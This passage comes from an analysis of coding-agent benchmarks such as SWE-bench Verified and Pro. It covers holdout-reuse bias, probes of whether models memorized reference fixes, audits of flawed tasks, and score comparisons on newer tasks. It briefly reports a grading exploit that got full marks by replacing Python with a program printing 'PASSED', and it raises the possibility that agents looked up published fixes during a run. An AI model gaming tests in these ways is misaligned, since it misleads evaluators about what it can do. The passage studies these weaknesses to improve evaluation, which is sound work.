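One way to limit overfitting from what the developer learns between runs is to reveal less. Dwork and colleagues designed a "reusable holdout" in which the analyst works freely on training data but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, Thresholdout compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that there was no sign of overfitting. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. After a fixed number of disagreements, it stops answering queries. In the pure-noise simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and the reported accuracy was within about four points of the true value.

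Coding benchmarks are far too small for the formal guarantee to apply. With a budget of one, the theorem's constants require more than five million held-out examples to answer 100 queries within five points of the truth at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their simulation used looser settings and 10,000 examples, which is still twenty times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

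Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism is simpler. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, the published score can improve at most twenty times, however many entries there are, so the participant gets little feedback to tune against. The worst-case error then grows only with the cube root of ln(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions.

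They also give a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the two entries' scores on the same examples. If a new harness and the old one get different results on 75 of Verified's 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the new one would have to solve at least nine more tasks than the old one to count as an improvement. A developer could adopt this rule privately at no cost.

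A public benchmark such as SWE-bench cannot enforce the Ladder's limits on score feedback, because anyone can download the tests and compute exact scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant controls several accounts, the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that publish their scores and copy each other's successful ideas are in a somewhat similar position, because they are all learning from the same tasks.

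A recent result states directly how the bias depends on feedback. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, study harness evolution, in which a model rewrites an agent's harness over several rounds and a validation set decides which version to keep. They prove that the validation score of the chosen harness exceeds its true rate by at most

√((ln F + ln(T + 1)) / 2m)

on average, where m is the number of validation tasks, T the number of rounds, and F the number of different feedback histories that the optimizing model could have received. The size and complexity of the harness do not appear in the formula. If the model receives no feedback, F is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for a fixed list of T + 1 candidates. The table gives the limit for 50 validation tasks and six rounds, the numbers in their main experiment.

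| Validation feedback after each round | Upper limit on the average bias |
|---|---|
| None | 14 points |
| Whether the harness improved | 25 points |
| The number of tasks solved | 51 points |
| Which tasks changed between pass and fail | Over 100 points, so no guarantee |

Wang and colleagues warn that the limit is informative only when ln F is small compared with the number of tasks. In their system, the optimizing model receives its accuracy and a list of tasks that changed, so the theorem guarantees very little there, and they rely on a separate test set for the final score. The formula is still useful for comparing practices. Developers normally improve a harness by reading complete logs of failed runs, which give them far more information than any row of the table covers.

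### Why earlier benchmarks held up

Evidence from other areas of machine learning is more reassuring than these worst cases, which suggest that popular benchmarks should have become useless long ago. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. It followed the original collection procedures as closely as possible and evaluated a wide range of published models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

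Later models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones. If overfitting from years of tuning had inflated the old scores, later models should have lost more, since they had more opportunity to adapt. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they changed only the rule for selecting images from the same pool, average accuracy moved by about 14 points. They could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

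Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It splits each test set into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. In most competitions the split is random, so the two parts should be equally hard. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, the most popular of which attracted 35,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Where the best entries seemed to have adapted to the public part, the effect was typically about one percentage point or less.

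Part of the explanation may be that competing models are alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. If candidates succeed and fail on the same images, their scores rise and fall together, so picking the best one gains little from luck. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers who act only on clear improvements are unknowingly following something like the Ladder.

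Candidates are probably also similar on coding benchmarks of 89 to 500 tasks. Variants of one harness with the same model will mostly solve the same tasks, which should keep the bias well below the figures for independent candidates. However, an image classifier normally gives the same answer each time, while an agent can fail a task it solved on an earlier run, so the scores of two identical agents still differ by a point or two.

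Size is the clearest difference. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that, even without allowing for similarity between models, this is enough to evaluate 257,397 models from a fixed list and have every score within one point of the truth, at 95% confidence. The standard error of a single score is about two points with 500 tasks and about five with 89. Most of the exceptions in the Kaggle study had small test sets. One had a public part of 90 examples, and two others had private parts of 100 and 209. A fourth had about 4,000 examples, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues attribute these gaps between public and private scores mainly to noise and faulty splits, not to adaptation, and suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. SWE-bench resembles the fourth competition in that all 2,294 of its test tasks come from only 12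 repositories.

Developers of coding agents also get much more feedback than Kaggle competitors, who see a score but not which examples produced it. A harness developer can read the issue, the hidden tests, the human fix and a full record of what the agent tried, then add what they learned directly to the prompt. Few changes to an image classifier can target specific failures this closely. If one added sentence lets the agent solve five more of the 500 tasks, the score rises by one percentage point.

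The importance of selection bias also depends on how readers use the score. The ImageNet result concerns models whose accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%, and a few points of bias leave the order intact over such a range. Coding benchmarks can also rank agents whose scores are far apart, since readers do not need to correct for selection bias to see that an agent at 60% beats one at 20%. But the ImageNet and Kaggle findings do not help to rank the three Lite entries with 147, 146 and 145 solved tasks, because the gaps between them are smaller than the effects that those studies treat as negligible.

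## Tests of whether models remember benchmark solutions

Contamination is hard to check for because the developers of the leading models do not publish their training data. Researchers can search the training data of some open models. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite a search that found 10.6% of the Verified tasks in the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model. For closed models, outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers to questions or in how it works through tasks.

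Remembering a fix inflates a model's resolve rate only when it turns a failure into a pass. A model that can recite a fix may still solve the task by ordinary debugging, or may use its memory on a task it would have solved anyway. Most of the published evidence concerns recitation, and much less of it shows how models use what they remember or how much this raises their scores.

### Reciting the fix

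OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a memory test on all 500 Verified tasks. GPT-5 questioned three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, the test ran as follows:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, the issue text, the gold patch and the tests. The model under test saw only what GPT-5 chose to reveal.
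2. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details. It could change the system prompt, the question and even the opening words of the other model's answer, and it could adapt to earlier replies.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
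5. People reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published.

In one of these cases, the task is to stop Django from querying the database when a login has no username. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task ID and part of the issue's title. GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote the condition from the gold patch, `if username is None or password is None`. The hint did not mention passwords, so this is good evidence of memorization. OpenAI calls the result the exact gold patch, but the condition is in the wrong place. It should come after the code that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put it before that code, so the method would reject any caller that supplies an email address instead, and the patch could well fail the tests.

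Given only a task ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. The change replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns so that a username cannot end in a line break. Nobody could guess this change from the ID, but the fix is easy enough that a model solving the task would probably find it without remembering it. Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment and four lines of code that a fix had deleted from astropy. This is weaker evidence that the model remembers the fix, because those lines were in the repository beforehand and an agent would see them on opening the file.

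OpenAI concludes that all three models saw at least some of the tasks or solutions in training. It does not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence of this, so the test does not give a contamination rate. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, although it later audited that benchmark too. Using the same method on SWE-bench Pro, it found rarer and milder cases of contamination and no complete gold patch.

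Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report recall rates in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts split each Verified issue into pieces, ordered from broad to specific. The model first saw the task ID and a few pieces, without the repository, the patch or the tests. After each round, the experts compared its answer with the hidden material, looking for details that the prompt had not yet revealed. They then either showed it another piece or asked for something more concrete. They sorted the results into four classes: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or symbols, recall of the repair logic, and recall of actual patch or test content.

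Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled patch or test content on more than 18% (at least 90 tasks). The 65% figure may partly reflect inference rather than memory, because a model that knows Django well can often infer which file handles logins. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on tasks too new for the models to have seen. Patch and test content is harder to infer, so the 18% figure is better evidence of memory.

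Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models the code just before each place that the gold patch changes, without the issue text, and asked them to continue it. They counted a task as memorized if the model reproduced at least one changed section word for word. The share of tasks that met this test ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Some changed sections may be a single predictable line, and the experiment covered only SWE-bench Verified, so it is unclear how often a model would reproduce one without having memorized it.

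In another experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch modifies and asked models to rewrite them from the issue, the rest of the file and the functions' names. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each model's output also appeared in the fixed version. For Claude 4 Opus, this was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on tasks from other popular repositories. GPT-4.1 reached only 8.3% on Verified. These results are strong evidence that Claude 4 Opus remembers the code, but not that it remembers the fixes, because a fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged. On the older tasks, the Claude models' output was closer to the fixed code than to the buggy code, but only by about two to six percentage points.

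### Naming the file from the issue alone

In a less direct test, the model reads an issue and names the file that needs changing, without seeing the repository. Liang and colleagues ran this test on ten models and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch. The averages below come from the individual results in their chart.

| Source of tasks | Tasks | Average of ten models | Best model (o3) |
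|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 64% | 69% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 50% | 59% |
| Other popular repositories, such as pandas | 245 | 50% | 55% |

Excluding issues that mention the file or an import statement does not remove the pattern. The averages become 59%, 57%, 39% and 37%.

Liang and colleagues see two effects here, memory of particular tasks and a bias towards the 12 SWE-bench repositories, but the results support only the first. A bias towards those repositories should also have helped models with newer issues from them, yet models did no better on these than on issues from other projects. The advantage is limited to the older SWE-bench issues, which is consistent with models remembering those issues and their fixes. It could also arise if models know older versions of the code better, or if the newer issues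 contain fewer clues. The small gap between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is weak evidence for any explanation, since OpenAI selected Verified for clearly written issues.

Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and added a version that also gives the model a list of the repository's files. They compared Verified with 500 issues from five BeetleBox projects and with SWE-rebench, which regularly collects new tasks. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

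| Source of tasks | Issue only: at least one correct file | Issue only: all files | With file list: at least one correct file | With file list: all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 65% | 83.6% | 76% |
| BeetleBox | 43% | 12.2% | 68.6% | 21% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 17.4% | 87.2% | 43.1% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34% | 12% | 74% | 28% |

They emphasise the columns for all files, where Verified leads by the widest margin, and argue that this is hard to explain unless the models remember the solutions. But naming all the files is easier when there is only one. The scores for one file and for all files are close together on Verified and far apart on the other sets, so fixes in the other sets evidently touch more files.

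The results for at least one file are a fairer comparison, and in them the advantage on Verified depends on what the model is given. With only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about twice as well on Verified as on SWE-rebench. With the file list, it did slightly better on the January tasks than on Verified, although those tasks are newer than the November 2024 training cut-off mentioned in the paper. The model has evidently learned the file paths of the SWE-bench projects unusually well. A real agent can list the files in seconds, so this may add little to its resolve rate.

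### Tests that only someone who knows the fix can pass

Memory matters most when the issue does not contain enough information to pass the tests. An audit in OpenAI's 2026 article suggests this is common among the hardest Verified tasks. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of these tasks (59.4%), which make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

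- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insist on details of the implementation that the issue does not specify.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the issue does not mention. One SymPy task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs, and the issue describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how the first kind of flaw favours a model that has seen the fix. The issue asks for diagrams to include type hints. The human fix happened to add a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import. If an agent produces correct diagrams but names its helper `read_annotation`, the tests crash before checking anything. A model trained on the pull request, or on a later version of pylint, has seen the name and can use it. The original SWE-bench filter against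 tests that call newly introduced functions should have removed this task, but evidently missed it.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 used knowledge from its training while working on a Django task. The task's tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and said that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1. OpenAI attributes the knowledge to Django's release notes. If that is right, removing SWE-bench's own files from the training data would not have prevented this. OpenAI would also have had to remove ordinary documentation that makes a model useful to people who work with Django.

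Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a different case in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model worked out a solution to a SWE-bench task, built it and tested it. Only then did it seem to remember the reference solution, whose helper functions it reproduced exactly. It may well have passed the task without remembering that solution.

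### How much memory adds to the score

The oldest way to check whether remembered solutions affect scores is to compare scores on tasks from different dates. The SWE-bench paper did this in 2023, and Yang and colleagues repeated it for SWE-agent in 2024, using the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

| Year of the task | Tasks | Solved with GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 105 | 17.1% |
| 2020 | 66 | 10.6% |
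| 2021 | 42 | 23.8% |
| 2022 | 57 | 21.1% |
| 2023 | 30 | 23.3% |

The agent's success did not clearly correlate with a task's age. If anything, the agent did better on newer tasks, whereas contamination should make it do better on older ones. This result is weak evidence about contamination, because the comparison needs tasks that the model cannot have seen. The model dates from November 2023, so at most some of the 30 tasks from that year qualify. It solved seven of the 30, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 41%. Differences in difficulty between years may also hide an effect. The method no longer works on SWE-bench for current models, because every task predates the end of their training data.

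OpenAI's evidence allows a rough estimate of how much memory could raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If it solved all of them from memory, remembering those tasks added 6.2 points to its Verified score. The true figure may be lower, because a capable model can sometimes guess a name from the conventions of the surrounding code. OpenAI also writes that models are more likely to solve tasks they saw in training, but it gives no numbers.

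Chen and colleagues tried to measure the effect by disguising the repositories so that the agent, mini-SWE-agent, would not recognise them, while keeping the bug and the tests the same. They reworded the issue, renamed files, functions and classes, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, became `LedgerSuite`. The agent sees only the new names, and the software translates its commands back to the original names before running them. The results are averages over three disguises.

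| Model | Original | Disguised | Increase in actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

The Gemini results cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memory, which may be why its drop is the largest. For the other three models, Chen and colleagues also tested each part of the disguise separately. The new names caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points and did not lower the other two models' scores, so paraphrasing a benchmark's issues would probably remove little of the advantage. For the two models with a published breakdown, more than 80% of the additional actions were for finding and reading code. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions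 instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

These drops of 6.0 to 14.4 points show that agents rely on familiar names, but not that they remember solutions. A programmer who has used Django for years would also be slower if someone renamed all its classes, and knowing Django well is a real skill. The new names may also be misleading, since "ledger" suggests accounting rather than database queries.

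To check whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their view that the disguise does not in itself make tasks harder, but the test is small and covers one model. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, which chance variation could easily hide. The new tasks may also come from less famous projects, which the model would have known less well, so the disguise would have had less effect.

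For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic recalculated scores without the tasks that models seemed to have memorized. A Claude-based auditor compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability of memorization. It looked for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other solutions were possible, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program checked for copied comments. Anthropic excluded a task if either method flagged any attempt by any of the models, and repeated the calculation for every possible probability threshold.

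Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. At Anthropic's reference threshold, which removes 8% to 15% of the tasks, its lead shrank by at most 3.5 points on Verified, Pro and Multilingual (a version of SWE-bench in nine programming languages). It still led by at least 9.6 points on Verified. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder tasks that the older models failed, but concludes that memorization does not explain its improvement. It also cites similar gains on internal benchmarks that were never in any training data.

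This is good evidence about the difference between the two models, but weaker evidence about how far either score exceeds what the model could do on unseen tasks, because the auditor sees only the finished patch. If a model remembers that the tests need a parameter named `edit_only` and writes everything else itself, its patch may look original.

In a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that the model still leads Opus 4.6 when tasks flagged for possible memorization are excluded. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the blogger ddxgz objects that Anthropic still reported the unfiltered score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro and did not identify the flagged tasks. The system card for Mythos Preview is more informative because it plots the filtered scores.

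OpenAI's audit gives another reason to doubt that Mythos Preview's 93.9% score reflects ability alone. The model failed about 30 of the 500 tasks on average. Even if all the failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed at least 51 tasks that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the issue. Either the model remembered details of the fixes, or it is very good at guessing what the tests require, or many of the 82 tasks are easier than the auditors believed. Anthropic's filter does not show which explanation is right, because it selects tasks by how closely a patch resembles the gold patch, not by whether the issue contained enough information to pass.

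## Comparisons with newer, rewritten and private tasks

If a model's score depends partly on solutions it saw in training, the model should do worse on tasks whose solutions it cannot have seen. The drop would measure how much exposure adds to a resolve rate, which memory probes mostly don't measure. Researchers have four main sources of unseen tasks: issues newer than the model, private code, rewritten versions of old tasks, and new tasks that engineers write for the purpose.

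Unseen tasks usually differ from the old ones in other ways, such as difficulty, programming language, length of the fix and quality of the tests. Any of these differences can lower a score as much as losing the benefit of memorization would, and most published comparisons fail to control for several of them.

### Other reasons for a drop

SWE-bench Verified consists mainly of small tasks. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, lists 455 of the 500 as tasks a human would finish within an hour. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, count 161 tasks whose fix changes only one or two lines.

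The size of the fix has a large effect on scores. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) ran one agent on 1,319 recent issues. The agent resolved 48% of the tasks where the human fix changes fewer than five lines in a single file, but under 10% of those where the fix spans at least three files or more than 100 lines. It resolved none where the fix touches seven or more files. A new benchmark with larger fixes than an older one would therefore produce much lower scores even if the model had seen neither.

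Test quality also affects these comparisons. Human reviewers screened Verified, whereas many newer sets rely on automatic checks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes an automatic pipeline for collecting tasks in many languages, reports that every model did substantially better on tasks labelled as cleanly solvable than on tasks with a flagged problem.

To attribute a drop to exposure, researchers would have to match the old and new tasks on all these points, or show that a model that had seen neither set does equally well on both. The second is hard with SWE-bench because every current model is newer than the benchmark's tasks.

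### SWE-bench Pro and its first scores

Deng and colleagues released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder successor to Verified with less risk of contamination. It has three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Open to anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startup codebases | Private, but with published scores |

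All the open-source repositories have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its code under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter AI companies from training on the code, but the code is still on GitHub, where a crawler can copy it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) points out that Anthropic screens Pro for signs of memorization, just as it screens Verified.

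The tasks are much larger than Verified's. Every fix changes at least 10 lines, and the average is 107 lines across four files. Besides Python, the public part covers Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task comes with a human-written list of requirements and the names of any new functions the tests call.

In their conclusion, Deng and colleagues contrast a 23% success rate for top models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 with more than 70% on Verified. Much of this difference of about 47 points has a cause other than contamination inflating the Verified scores.

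| Model | Public part, $2 limit per task | Public part, no stated cost limit | Commercial part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | – | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | – | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | – | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | – | 3.6% |

The 23% figure comes from runs with a limit of $2 per task. The two models with results both with and without the limit scored 16 and 25 points higher without it. Under the limit, nearly three quarters of GPT-5's failed runs at high effort ended before the agent submitted a patch. Task wording matters just as much. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% when Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and function names. Exposure cannot explain either difference, because the models and the underlying bugs stayed the same.

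The commercial part is a better test of exposure because its code was never public. Scores on it averaged about six points lower than scores on the public part with the $2 limit. If the commercial runs had no such limit, they should be compared with the middle column instead, which gives gaps of 26 points for GPT-5 and 34 for Claude Sonnet 4. The smaller gaps are probably the relevant ones, though, because all six models in the commercial results also have public-part results with the limit, and only two have them without it.

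This drop suggests that results on open-source projects do not fully carry over to company code. Attributing the drop to exposure would require comparing public and commercial tasks with the same languages, fix sizes and documentation quality. Startups may document their code less thoroughly, for example, which would make the tasks harder for anyone new to the code.

The held-out part matches the public one more closely because Deng and colleagues built both the same way from the same kind of repository. They keep it for future checks and have published no scores on it. Its repositories are also on GitHub, so a model could have trained on its fixes too. A drop in score from the public part to the held-out part would therefore mainly reflect tuning on the public tasks or training on the published benchmark files.

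### From 23% to 80% in eight months

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models' scores on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at medium effort with the $2 limit, so part of the rise probably reflects larger budgets. The rise is 37 points when measured from the best score without the limit, which was 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

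A rise this fast makes sense if the original gap came mostly from small budgets and longer tasks, since newer models handle long tasks better. It is harder to explain if contamination had inflated Verified scores by 47 points. That would mean the models of September 2025 could solve only about a quarter of unseen issues, and their successors more than tripled that share in eight months.

However, the rise does not show that Verified was free of contamination. Memorization could have added ten points to a model's Verified score even if Pro was also harder for unrelated reasons. The 80.3% may also partly reflect memorization, because the public tasks had been online since September 2025 and later models may have trained on them.

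OpenAI reported these scores in July 2026, in an audit of the benchmark's tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of all tasks). A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier advice to switch from Verified to Pro.

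These faults can raise or lower a score. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, and some descriptions omit a requirement or suggest the wrong behaviour, so correct solutions fail. Other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

The audit also allows a rough check on the 80.3% score, which corresponds to 587 solved tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, as the agents found, the agent must have solved at least 56 of them. If 249 are broken, as the engineers found, it must have solved at least 105. Lenient tests are the main fault in about 30 of the tasks flagged by the agents and 69 of those flagged by the engineers. Excluding these leaves at least 26 to 36 passes on tasks where OpenAI would expect a correct solution to fail. As with the flawed Verified tasks, memory, good guesses or overly strict auditors could explain these passes, but the agent may also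 have looked up some published fixes during the run.

### The repaired version of Pro

In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of the public part, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks that AI agents and a human auditor had flagged. The team discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391 others, leaving 642. When they changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix tried to solve it from the new text alone. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

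They also changed how the benchmark runs. The agent can reach only the server that hosts its model, and the tests run on a fresh copy of the environment with only the agent's patch applied. Under the old procedure, the tests ran in the environment the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed the weakness of this with a script that got full marks without editing any source code, by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED".

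On V2, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%), and the weakest of eleven systems solved 87.2%. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports scores for the same small models on both versions, which gives an idea of how much the repairs contributed. Before the paper's additional training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 25.0% on the original and 37.9% on V2, and the 9B version scored 31.9% and 48.8%. Even if the 4B model had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to 28.5%, so most of its gain must have come from the repaired tasks and the new grading. Revising the benchmark can therefore raise an unchanged model's score by 13 to 17 points, about as much as the largest drop when Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories.

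V2 does not rule out memorization, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, because the fixes are older than the models. But the repairs provide some evidence that recall was limited. In one task from vuls, a security scanner, the tests required the application name `Sample`, while the original instructions led agents to keep the full `Sample.app`. A model that had memorized the fix could have dropped the ending, yet every configuration failed. The same happened on 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions Dan and colleagues later repaired. They chose tasks for repair partly because agents had failed them, so these 27 are not a fair sample.

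With scores this close to 100%, V2 can no longer distinguish a strong model that remembers the fixes from one that does not. The 51 hard tasks that Dan and colleagues selected show how difficulty alone can separate two models. GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30, though the two do about equally well on the other 591 tasks.

### Tasks dated after the model

A dated stream is a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues so that evaluators can pick tasks newer than a given model. Zhang and colleagues' dated stream, SWE-bench-Live, started with issues from January 2024 to April 2025 in 93 Python repositories. With identical settings on both benchmarks, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Leaderboard entries on Verified had already passed 60%, so using those scores instead would have widened the gap by about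 17 points just because their setups were more elaborate.

The remaining 24 points do not measure the difference between seen and unseen tasks, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and could have seen many of the fixes for the SWE-bench-Live tasks, most of which date from 2024. If exposure had helped, the resolve rate should have been lower for the newest tasks. Instead, it dipped slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and recovered in the first quarter of 2025. This pattern gives no sign that ordinary exposure on GitHub raised the score, although the effect may be stronger for SWE-bench's own tasks, which have been online as a benchmark since 2023.

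Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench's repositories. Their agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 new tasks from those repositories and 18.89% of the new tasks from other projects, even though the other projects are smaller. The difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The comparison also barely covers Django and SymPy, which supply more than half of SWE-bench. Of the 216 tasks, 210 come from matplotlib, pylint, Sphinx and xarray, only two come from SymPy, and none comes from Django.

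The other main stream, SWE-rebench, runs every model five times in the same simple harness and marks a result as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model's release. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on Verified with those on two batches of new tasks. The table shows five of the models it tested.

| Model | Verified | January 2025 tasks | March–April 2025 tasks |
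|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |

All seven models with a Verified score did worse on SWE-rebench's March–April tasks. But people screened Verified by hand, while a language model labels the quality of SWE-rebench's tasks. Its labels for test correctness matched human labels only 67% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues accept that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue description, which would lower scores.

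Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids part of this problem. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on Verified and by 2.6 on the January tasks, but scored 0.6 points lower on the newest ones. This is consistent with an improvement partly specific to SWE-bench, from either memorization or training on similar tasks, but the differences on the new tasks are small enough to be due to chance.

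GPT-4.1 is the only model that did noticeably worse on the newer batch. It came out in April 2025, so its developers could have trained it on the January fixes. The three 2024 models in the table could not have been trained on either batch and did slightly better on the newer one, so harder tasks do not seem to explain GPT-4.1's drop. But the batches are small, about 117 and 105 tasks judging by the percentages, and the choice of tasks adds five or six points of uncertainty to the difference, which is more than the drop. The published standard errors of about one point cover only the variation between runs.

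By April 2026, the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard was using 57 tasks from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, followed closely by GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with 64.4%. Memory of the fixes cannot have contributed to GPT-5.2's score, because the fixes were written after its release. Later models had no visible advantage. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 62.8%, as did GLM-5, which joined the leaderboard in mid-February. GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.1, joined in April and scored 62.7%. These results show how well the models perform without exposure, but not how much exposure raises their scores on older benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15.5 points lower here than the 80.8% Anthropic reports for it on Verified, but the two evaluations also differ in harness, repositories and task screening.

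Scores can also change from month to month for reasons unrelated to exposure. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% on the February ones. Between the two, the maintainers removed an 80-step limit and the worked examples in the prompt, and for some tasks they began telling agents the names of the functions that the tests call. If they had made the reverse changes, the 20-point drop would have looked like an effect of contamination.

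A stream of dated tasks would give convincing evidence of contamination if a model's score dropped right after the end of its training data, with the same repositories, similar fixes and an unchanged harness before and after that date. Older models' scores should not drop at that date.

### Old tasks in disguise

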